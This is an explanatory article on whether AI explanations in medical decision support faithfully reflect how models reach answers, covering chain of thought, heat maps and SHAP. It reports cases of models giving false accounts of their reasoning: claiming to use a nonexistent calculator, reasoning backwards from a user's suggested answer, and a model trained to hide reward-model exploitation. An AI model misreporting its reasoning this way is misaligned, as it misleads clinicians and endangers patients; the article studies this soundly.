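# Faithful self-explanation by AI systems: when a model's stated reasons are not its real ones, and what that does to medical decisions

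## What an explanation of an AI decision claims

An explanation of an AI decision is a claim about why a model gave its answer. Doctors see these explanations in clinical decision support software, which takes in a patient's record, a scan or an emergency call and returns a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a warning. The explanation may be text, a list of numbers or a coloured patch on an X-ray. In any form, it can be wrong about the model even when every fact it gives about the patient is true.

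*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text) that assesses two patients for heart disease. Their profiles differ only in age, but the model gives different answers. One record in the study describes a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain other than angina, a normal resting ECG, a flat ST segment (one stretch of the heart's electrical trace), normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure. Suppose the model finds no heart disease in this man but does find it in a man of 65 with the same results. When the doctor asks about the older man, the model writes that his chest pain and flat ST segment point to disease. The younger man has the same pain and ST segment, so the difference in age must have changed the model's answer. An explanation that omits age is therefore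 unfaithful, even though a cardiologist might well find it sensible.

Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so the switch points to age only if each answer stays the same when the question is repeated. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 ways of explaining models that process language, gives a general version of this principle for explanations that score each feature of the input: if two inputs differ in one feature and the model's predictions differ, the explanation must give that feature some weight. The rule can only catch failures, since an explanation might mention age and still be wrong about everything else.

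### Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness

The vocabulary comes largely from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness there means how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility means how convincing the explanation is to people. Accuracy is a property of the answer, not the explanation. The answer "heart disease" is accurate if the patient has heart disease. One can check accuracy by examining the patient and plausibility by asking readers whether the explanation convinces them. Faithfulness is harder to check because it requires comparing the explanation with the model's reasoning, which nobody can simply look up.

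Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Cardiologists who approve of the paragraph about the ST segment are judging only its plausibility. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme case of each property. A printout of every number inside the model would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If doctors listed the findings they would rely on and were then shown that list as the model's reasons, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but have no connection with the model. An explanation that looks odd could therefore mean either that the model reasons oddly or that the explanation misdescribes it.

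An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with this system than without it because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers, even though every highlight is a false claim about what the model used.

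The meaning of "the true reasoning process" is not entirely clear. Lyu and colleagues reject the field's common working assumption that two models which always give the same outputs must reason in the same way. Their counterexample is persuasive, since different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by quite different procedures. Mayne and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related cases, which they measure using pairs of similar patients. This behavioural reading is probably the one that matters to a doctor, who needs to know what the model will do with the next patient.

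Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter and simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information, and on some inputs it will not match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of cases than keep proving by counterexample that no method is faithful everywhere.

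### Four combinations of answer and explanation

Accuracy and faithfulness vary independently, which gives four possible cases. When the clinician decides, she usually sees only how plausible the explanation is, not whether it is accurate or faithful, and she can go wrong in any of the four. The earlier example of the 65-year-old man illustrates them, this time with a model whose answer depends on age.

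Suppose he does have heart disease, and the model correctly says so and faithfully names age as the deciding factor. The clinician may still mistake this report of what influenced the model for a medical argument. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) warn that clinicians may take a correlation for a cause when an explanation presents it to them. The clinician may also make the opposite error, finding "because he is 65" a weak reason and rejecting a correct diagnosis.

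Suppose instead that the model's answer is still right, but its explanation cites the chest pain and the ST segment. She concludes that the model weighs these findings roughly as a cardiologist would. Further tests confirm the diagnosis, so nothing about this patient corrects her. Later, the model clears a man of 42 who has the same findings and does have the disease. She believes that it has taken the ST segment into account, and she sends him home.

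A faithful explanation is most useful when the model's answer is wrong. If the model reports disease in a healthy man of 65 and explains that his age decided it, the clinician can see how little the model had to go on and overrule it. Her likely mistake is to assume that a strange reason for a wrong answer means the explanation feature is broken, when a faithful account of a bad decision should look bad. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method should explain incorrect predictions as well as it explains correct ones, so they don't want tests of faithfulness to use correct answers supplied by people. However, if the model's real reason happens to sound respectable, the clinician may accept the wrong answer because of it.

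The remaining case is a wrong answer with an unfaithful explanation. The man is healthy, the model reports disease, and the explanation cites his chest pain and ST segment. A careful clinician checks the record and finds both. She concludes that the model had clinical grounds for its answer and may order an invasive test. But she can only confirm from the record that the ST segment is flat, not that the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar situation, in which a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

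### The kinds of explanation a clinician meets

What an explanation claims depends on who or what produced it, and when. A clinician who gives a language model a case and asks for its reasons gets a self-explanation, the model's account of its own answer in ordinary language. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) lists several forms. The model may pick out the words in the record that mattered most. It may also offer a counterfactual, which describes how changing a fact would change the answer, such as "if this patient were under 50, the answer would be no." Anyone can test a counterfactual by editing the record and running the model again.

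The chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, is also counted as an explanation. Because it comes first, it can influence the answer, whereas a post-hoc explanation, written after the answer, cannot have caused it. A chain of thought therefore implies a larger claim, that these steps led to this conclusion.

For images, the explanation is usually a heat map, a coloured overlay on the parts of the scan that supposedly drove the output. The map indicates only where those parts are, not what the model detected in them. A red patch over the base of the left lung could mean that the model detected fluid there, or that it responded to the edge of a drainage tube.

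For records with separate items, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, software often gives each item a feature score, a number for how much it pushed the answer one way or the other. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, compute these scores from a simpler model that approximates the opaque one. The scores describe the simpler model directly, and the opaque model only as far as the approximation holds. Amann and colleagues point out that the approximation may fail for some inputs, and that the simpler model is not guaranteed to use the same features as the original.

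Finally, one model may explain another's output, as when a developer adds a text generator to a program that classifies scans. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss generators trained on examples of written explanations. This training rewards text that resembles the examples, whether or not it describes how the classifier works. A reader may be unable to tell the result from a self-explanation, even though the generator had at most the patient's data and the classifier's output to work from. Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from other models that had given the same answers, and found the models' own explanations somewhat more informative.

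### From MYCIN to neural networks

Medical software could once explain itself with little risk of this sort. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the early 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules supplied by experts to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. Its explanations started as a debugging aid. Members of the project recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Shortliffe added a command to display the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language, and that the group then saw that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis, who joined later, turned the command into WHY and added another, HOW.

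*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The printed reply is that the fact will help determine the category of the organism. The program lists what it has already established, that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Then it prints the rule: if the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, weighted 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level, to the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. HOW moves down a level, so when the doctor asks how the program established that the organism was gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of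 the question.

These replies matched the procedure because of how MYCIN was built. During each consultation, it kept a tree of every goal it pursued, every rule it tried and whether each rule succeeded. Its rules used only about 60 basic components, each with an English template, so an explanation was a translation of the rule that had just run. The one exception was the code that chose which rule to try next. The explanation routines did not read that code, and programmers had instead written their knowledge of it into the routines by hand.

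A faithful explanation may not justify the decision it explains. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) examined a MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under 8. MYCIN could show that a child's age had excluded the drug, but not why age should matter, because its rules did not include the fact that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. It also could not justify pursuing one hypothesis before another, since it often just applied its rules in numerical order. Similarly, a faithful explanation would show the heart patient's doctor that age decided the matter, but she would have to judge for herself whether it should have.

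A neural network has no such rules to print. It consists of many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Lyu and colleagues note that every node in a decision tree denotes a decision rule, while what a node or layer of a neural network represents is far more opaque. A complete log of the computation is possible in principle, but it would again be a useless printout of numbers. Someone therefore has to produce the explanation separately, and it is no longer guaranteed to match the decision.

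Some researchers would go back to models that people can read, such as regressions and decision trees. Amann and colleagues reply that people can read these models only if their complexity and the number and type of their inputs are limited. Jacovi and Goldberg add that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody tests it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in many language models that sets how much weight each word gets in the next step of the computation. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that use. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model was trained to put hardly any attention on "he" and "she", yet its predictions still depended on gender.

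Explanations affect safety because decision-makers use them to decide when to overrule the system. As MYCIN's developers stressed, physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on a program's advice, so they must understand its basis. Without any explanation, they may ignore good advice. Amann and colleagues discuss a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a probable cardiac arrest. The system did not show what in the call had triggered the alert, and in a randomised trial dispatchers rarely acted on the alerts adequately. The missing explanation and the many false alarms are both possible causes. An unfaithful explanation creates a different danger, because the dispatcher may judge the alert by reasons unrelated to whether it deserves trust. Agarwal and colleagues describe a clinical case in which a doctor accepts such an explanation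 without checking it and the patient gets the wrong treatment.

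## How a language model writes its explanation, and where it departs from the decision

Unlike MYCIN, a language model explains an answer the same way it wrote the answer, by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes all the text so far through a stack of layers and computes a score for every token that could come next. No step looks up why the model gave an earlier answer. When the model writes the explanation and what text it already has therefore determine what the explanation can depend on.

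### When the answer comes first

When the doctor asks why the model diagnosed heart disease in the 65-year-old man, the model has his record, its own answer and her question. It could write a good paragraph about the ST segment from these alone. A medical student given the record and the diagnosis could do the same without knowing how the original doctor reached it.

The model may have two advantages over the student. First, its attention mechanism lets later tokens draw on intermediate results computed at earlier ones, so some trace of the computation behind "heart disease" may still be available while it writes the explanation. Second, it has the same weights that produced the answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) points out that a model could in principle use those weights to simulate its earlier decision, but cites earlier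 work that found language models poor at modelling themselves. The paper also notes that an explanation could match the model's behaviour without any self-knowledge, if the model imitates people well enough both when it classifies and when it explains.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recorded a clear case of a model explaining a calculation it had not done (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, using a method called circuit tracing. They trained a second, more readable network to reproduce much of the model's internal activity. The units of this network, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "ends in 9". For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph showing how features strengthened or weakened one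 another on the way to the output. Because the graph describes the second network, they tested it by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether the output changed as expected from the graph.

One prompt asked for 36 + 59, and the model answered 95. The graph showed two parallel routes to that answer. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95, but it is a different calculation from the one in the graph.

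Post-hoc explanations also fail to fully reflect the decision process in ordinary classification. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, had three models sort 200 food-recall notices by type of hazard and 200 snippets of film reviews by sentiment. They then asked each model which phrases had mattered most. The phrases often matched those that human annotators had marked, but did not fully reflect how the models had made their decisions. The models were small (2 to 8 billion parameters), so the gap may differ in size in current systems.

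### When the reasoning comes first

Each step in a chain of thought becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so the steps can help produce the answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, disabled some of the internal representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses for reasoning. Its scores on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

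A chain of thought can influence a model's answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues compared chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Haiku with graphs of the model's computation. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph confirmed that it computed the square root of 64 to reach its answer. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no evidence of a real calculation, and the model was apparently guessing.

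The remaining chain of thought is the most instructive for medicine. The model again had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, but this time the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as the cosine. Its written reasoning went from the cosine to the final answer, although the model had worked backwards from the user's figure. When the researchers changed that figure, the chain of thought ended at the new one. In the square-root problem, by contrast, changing the suggested answer did not alter the model's result.

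In the backwards case, the written 0.8 probably helped produce the final 4, but the explanation misstates where the 0.8 came from. Similarly, if a referral letter mentions a suspected clot in the lung, a model could pick out the breathlessness and fast pulse, reason from them to a clot, and never mention the letter. Each step would follow from the one before, even though the letter had determined which steps the model wrote.

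Asking a model to explain its predictions may also change them, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues note in the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). A hospital that tested a model giving only answers and later had it write out its reasoning would therefore have to test it again.

### When the reasoning is hidden and the user sees a summary

Some systems write a long chain of thought that the user never sees. OpenAI adopted this arrangement with its o1 model in 2024 and showed users a model-written summary instead. That summary can depend on the chain of thought, the final answer, the developer's instructions to the summariser, and what the summariser tends to include in an explanation.

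The explanation the doctor reads is now two steps away from the decision, and either step can go wrong. Suppose the hidden trace for the 65-year-old opens with the observation that a man of his age probably has heart disease, followed by forty lines on the ST segment. A summariser that keeps whatever takes up the most space will drop the age. Or the summary may be accurate, but the trace itself may be unfaithful, like the backwards cosine calculation. The doctor cannot detect either fault from the summary. Her hospital could check the summary against the trace if the developer released the trace, but would still need another test to find out whether the trace was faithful.

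Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a similar loss when a language model puts the output of another explanation method into words. The resulting text can omit causes, overinterpret them or invent them. They suggest adding a verification step, which is sensible for summaries of reasoning too.

### Why explanations and decisions come apart

Experiments by Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model can report some of what it represents internally, but that it also uses a good deal that it cannot report. The most common view, that a model cannot observe its own computation, is therefore probably too strong. Herrewijnen and colleagues, for example, state without qualification that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to be genuine introspection.

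The Jacobian lens is a tool for finding internal states that make a language model more likely to produce a particular word. If h is the model's internal state at some layer and h_final is its state at the last layer, from which it computes the next token, then the lens is the average J = E[∂h_final/∂h], taken over many positions in a thousand sample texts. It measures how a small change in h would, on average, shift the model's current and later output. Multiplying a state by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce. Averaging picks out what the model could put into words in general, not just what it is about to output in one text.

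Gurnee and colleagues then split the representation of a concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped either the readable part or the remainder for that of a different sport. Swapping the readable part put the new answer among the model's five most likely words in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

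In a further experiment, the model used the fact that a text was in Spanish in one way to write and in another way to answer questions about it. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced the readable representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. It could also still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The same pattern appeared across eight passages.

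The researchers found something similar with line length. While the model was continuing a text and breaking its lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the count had no effect on where it broke the line. When they asked for the width, the count appeared and the model answered correctly. So a question can put information into a form the model can report. But the model still did not report that the width determined where the line broke.

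Despite this division, some self-explanations may still be faithful, because the model often answers multi-step questions using the same representations that it can report. Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it internally represents "spider", and swapping this for "ant" changes its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5. By contrast, disabling the most active readable representations hardly affected its scores on multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification. Self-explanations may therefore be more reliable for a diagnosis that the model works out in stages than for one that it recognises at once. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this on clinical cases, and their lens handles only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

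Training can also cause a model's explanation to differfrom how it reached its answer. The model learns to explain from explanations that people wrote, including textbooks and case reports, but it learns to answer by having its weights adjusted until its answers are right. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the arithmetic mismatch to this difference. The model learned the carrying method from what people write when asked how they add, while its own way of adding developed separately. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of discussions of chest pain can produce what a cardiologist would say about it, regardless of how much the pain affected its answer.

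Developers then train models further on ratings from people or from a reward model, a network that stands in for human judges. These ratings are based on the text, not on the computation that produced it. If a clear clinical argument gets higher ratings than an admission that the model relied mostly on the patient's age, training will favour the argument. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter their users, as a reason why self-explanations seem so convincing. This account is plausible, but it does not establish how much of the gap between explanation and decision is due to ratings.

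One experimental model shows that training can make a model's reported motives differ from what drives its behaviour. Its developers trained it to exploit known quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and penalised it for mentioning them. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature representing these quirks was active in all 100 conversations they tried, and suppressing such features changed the soup ingredient to vegetables. The developers deliberately trained the model to conceal its motives, so the case doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

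A model may settle on its answer before it writes its reasons. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". They found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined. When Gurnee and colleagues changed a planned rhyme from "fight" to "light", the preceding word changed from "coming" to "morning" to fit. Similarly, if a shortcut such as the ward name in a record immediately suggests heart disease, a model may write its chain of thought to reach that diagnosis. Neither study traced this in a medical chain of thought, so it is a reasonable but unconfirmed worry for clinical use.

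### Tracing a diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues traced some short medical answers, and the main example is encouraging. They described to the model a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes, and had it choose one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure.

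The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. Their strongest input came from the pregnancy, followed by the blood pressure. They in turn activated features for visual problems and for protein in the urine, another sign of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely question became whether the woman had a reduced appetite, which fits gallbladder disease. The stated diagnosis therefore did influence the choice of question. But the doctor could not tell from the explanation that the pregnancy counted for much more than the liver enzymes.

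A second case is harder to interpret. A 45-year-old man had become tired and short of breath over a month, and his ankles swelled by evening. The model proposed asking about chest pain because, it said, the answer would change the urgency of further tests and could point to a heart attack or angina. In the graph, the swollen ankles and breathlessness fed into features for heart failure, as they should. The features for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against the other or whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced it, so the rationale may be true but the graph does not confirm it.

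These are textbook cases with fairly obvious candidate diagnoses. The researchers estimate that circuit tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small fraction of the mechanism. It can show that a particular explanation was wrong, or that one part of it was right, but it cannot yet give a doctor a complete account to compare with what the model wrote.

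### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Some experiments suggest that models do have a degree of privileged access to their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of their answer to a question without first writing the answer, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even or odd, or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models could not use chain of thought when making the prediction. The researchers then asked the original question in a separate session and compared the answer with the prediction.

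Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on kinds of data that the training had not included. Binder and colleagues then trained both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, to predict Llama's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples. Llama still had an accuracy advantage of 17 per cent. GPT-4o should have done at least as well if the examples contained everything useful for the prediction.

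*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make one of them better at predicting itself, without any introspection. One of Binder and colleagues' results partly answers this objection. When they retrained a model to change its behaviour, its predictions followed the new behaviour. But self-prediction failed on tasks that required reasoning about long outputs, such as a story. Even a perfect score would only show that a model can predict its own answers. A doctor who asks why the model diagnosed heart disease wants to know which facts led to the diagnosis, and this experiment does not measure that.

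Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models' reports about their internal states more directly. He argues that conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection from confabulation, a sincere but invented account, so he injected a known concept into the model and checked its report against that. He first told the model that someone might inject a "thought". While it was running, he added the internal representation of a concept, such as text in capital letters, to its activity, then asked whether it noticed a thought and what the thought was about. According to Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials and almost never reported a thought when none had been injected.

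The absence of false alarms is impressive because a model that was only playing along would also claim to notice thoughts in the control trials. The models' descriptions of the thoughts are much less convincing. Claude Opus 4.1 called one injected concept "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments prompted by the wording of the question. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open models, which outside researchers can inspect. These models could often detect that something was wrong without being able to say what, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A clinical model that behaved like this might detect that something unusual had influenced its answer, then name a familiar finding instead of the real cause.

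Macar and colleagues found that models detected planted concepts best when acting as the trained assistant, and conclude that this ability comes largely from the training that follows the initial learning from text. Developers may therefore be able to increase models' self-knowledge. For now, a success rate of one in five on a planted concept is evidence against the claim that models have no access to their own internal states, but a poor basis for believing any particular explanation.

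### The comparison with human confabulation

People also give reasons that are not their real ones. The classic paper on this, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left one by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have little direct access to the causes of their judgements and instead offer reasons that would plausibly explain them. On this view, a person's account is accurate when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

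A doctor may be mistaken about why she suspected heart disease, and her mistake closely resembles that of the model that claimed to carry the 1. A false account of one's own reasoning need not involve any intention to deceive, so the model is excused from the charge of lying. It is also unfair to demand perfect self-knowledge from software when the doctor using it may not have it either.

The stockings experiment is a reason to doubt self-reports, the model's as much as the shoppers'. Doctors also know many of the ways other doctors go wrong, such as fixing on the first diagnosis or being swayed by a dramatic recent case, and they can ask a colleague about them. They have much less experience of a system that adds numbers by combining a rough estimate with a table of last digits. A hidden influence in one model can also affect patients in every hospital that uses that model.

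A hospital can run a model on the same patient's record a hundred times, changing one detail each time, with no memory carried over between runs. The stockings experiment can't be repeated this way with a shopper, who would remember the earlier visits to the table.

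## Heat maps and feature scores computed from outside the model

Developers can also explain a model without having it write anything. They apply a fixed calculation to its internal values, or run it many times on altered versions of the same input, and turn the results into a heat map or a list of scores. No language model composes these explanations, so they cannot be imitations of what a cardiologist would write. But each calculation depends on assumptions, and its result can misdescribe the model.

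### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Many image classifiers in radiology are convolutional networks, which slide layers of small pattern detectors across a scan. Each detector in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers for how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the scan. The network combines these maps into a score for each finding, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

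Grad-CAM, the most familiar heat-map method, works backwards from one of these scores. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the calculation in two steps. The first finds a weight for each feature map k:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

Here S is the score for the finding, A^k_ij is the value of feature map k in the cell at row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The derivative is the rate at which the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly, so α_k is the average influence of pattern k. The second step adds up the feature maps using these weights and replaces any negative total with zero:

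L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

Software then enlarges this grid to the size of the scan and lays it over the image in colour.

Because the second step adds up the detectors' weighted values, a heat map can show where the model found evidence but not what it found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector for the edge of a collapsed lung has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 in one cell, and a detector for plastic tubing has a weight of 1 and a value of 2 in another. Both cells total 2 and appear in the same shade of red. Replacing negative totals also makes a cell that counted against pneumothorax look the same as one that made no difference.

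The grid is also very coarse. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) tested chest X-ray classifiers whose grids had 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covered about 2 per cent of the image. For DenseNet-121, a widely used network, the box drawn around a Grad-CAM hot spot typically had 2.8 times the area of the radiologist's box. Enlarging the grid smooths its edges but adds no detail. A cell's value can also depend on pixels well outside its own square, because every layer combines neighbouring cells from the layer before.

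Some networks, including DenseNet-121, compute the score by averaging each feature map over the whole scan, multiplying the averages by fixed weights and adding the results. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that the heat map in these networks is a rearrangement of the score. Before negative cells are set to zero, the cells add up to the score, apart from a constant. The map is therefore faithful to the last step of the computation, but for the same reason it cannot independently check the result.

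### How SHAP divides up a risk score

SHAP gives each input a share of the model's output. It borrows a solution that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payment. The share of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The second bracket is the change that input i makes when it joins the set. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The share is therefore the average effect of adding input i, over every order in which one could add the inputs.

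Take a made-up model that estimates the risk of heart disease from age and the ST segment alone. All the percentages are invented.

| | Normal ST segment | Flat ST segment |
|---|---|---|
| Age 45 | 10% | 16% |
| Age 65 | 30% | 50% |

The patient is 65 and has a flat ST segment, so his risk is 50 per cent. The model cannot run with a blank where the age should be, so SHAP has to put something in place of an absent input. Suppose it uses the values of a reference patient, aged 45 with a normal ST segment, whose risk is 10 per cent. With two inputs there are only two orders, each with a weight of one half:

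φ_age = ½(30 − 10) + ½(50 − 16) = 27

φ_ST = ½(16 − 10) + ½(50 − 30) = 13

The shares add up to 40 points, the difference between the patient's risk and the reference patient's. A doctor could easily misread the ST segment's share of 13 points. She might expect a 65-year-old with a normal ST segment to have a risk of 37 per cent, but the model gives him 30 per cent. Age and the ST segment together raise the risk by 14 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits those 14 points equally between them.

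Now suppose the reference patient is 65 with a normal ST segment, as might happen in a hospital where most heart patients are about that age. Age now gets 0 points and the ST segment gets 20, although neither the model nor the patient has changed. Both lists are correct, because the first compares the patient with a healthy man of 45 and the second with a healthy man of his own age. A doctor who saw only the second list, without being told about the comparison, could reasonably conclude that the model ignores age.

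In practice the software usually averages over many reference patients, whom someone has to choose. Drawing the missing values from patients at random can create impossible records, such as a pregnant man of 70. Drawing them only from patients who match on the known inputs avoids this, but it can attribute part of the prediction to an input that has no effect on the model. Suppose a model uses only age, assigning a 50 per cent risk to everyone aged 65 or over and 10 per cent to everyone else. Half the patients are 65 or over, and exactly those patients draw a pension. Since either fact reveals the other, SHAP with matched sampling would attribute 10 percentage points of an older patient's risk to his age and 10 to his pension, even though the model doesn't use the pension.

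With 20 inputs there are over a million sets to try, so the software normally estimates the shares from a sample. LIME, the other common method, is simpler. It makes random changes to the patient's record, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a weighted sum to the answers, giving the most weight to versions close to the original. Different random changes can produce different scores. For this reason, *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a 2025 review of AI in surgery by Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues, advises caution with LIME in high-stakes decisions.

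### When two methods disagree

These methods measure different things, so they can give different explanations of one prediction. Chapagai and colleagues compared all three on chest X-rays, using two classifiers they had trained on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. They calculated each explanation's "enrichment", the share of the highlighting that fell on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupied. Highlighting spread evenly over the image would score 1.

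For DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed on which X-rays had the most chest-centred explanations, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.79 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). LIME agreed only weakly with either. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, at 0.51 to 0.62, but Grad-CAM agreed only weakly with them, at 0.08 to 0.22. A hospital therefore can't pick one method by majority vote and use it for every model. The correlations may also overstate the agreement, because they compare only one number per map, and two maps could have the same enrichment but highlight opposite lungs.

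Other comparisons have found smaller differences. In the tuberculosis study *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, Grad-CAM and another method, XRAI, usually highlighted similar regions of the same X-ray but occasionally differed in how large or severe the abnormality looked. The comparison covered only ten X-rays, half of which the model had wrongly called abnormal.

### Scrambling the model to test the map

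Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of heat maps that does not require knowing the right explanation. If a map depends on what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. They took Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. At each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals.

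In another version of the test, they shuffled the labels on sets of small images of digits and clothing, then trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. The networks could only guess the labels of new images. The medical equivalent would be to assign diagnoses to CT scans at random. A heat map that looked the same after such training could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

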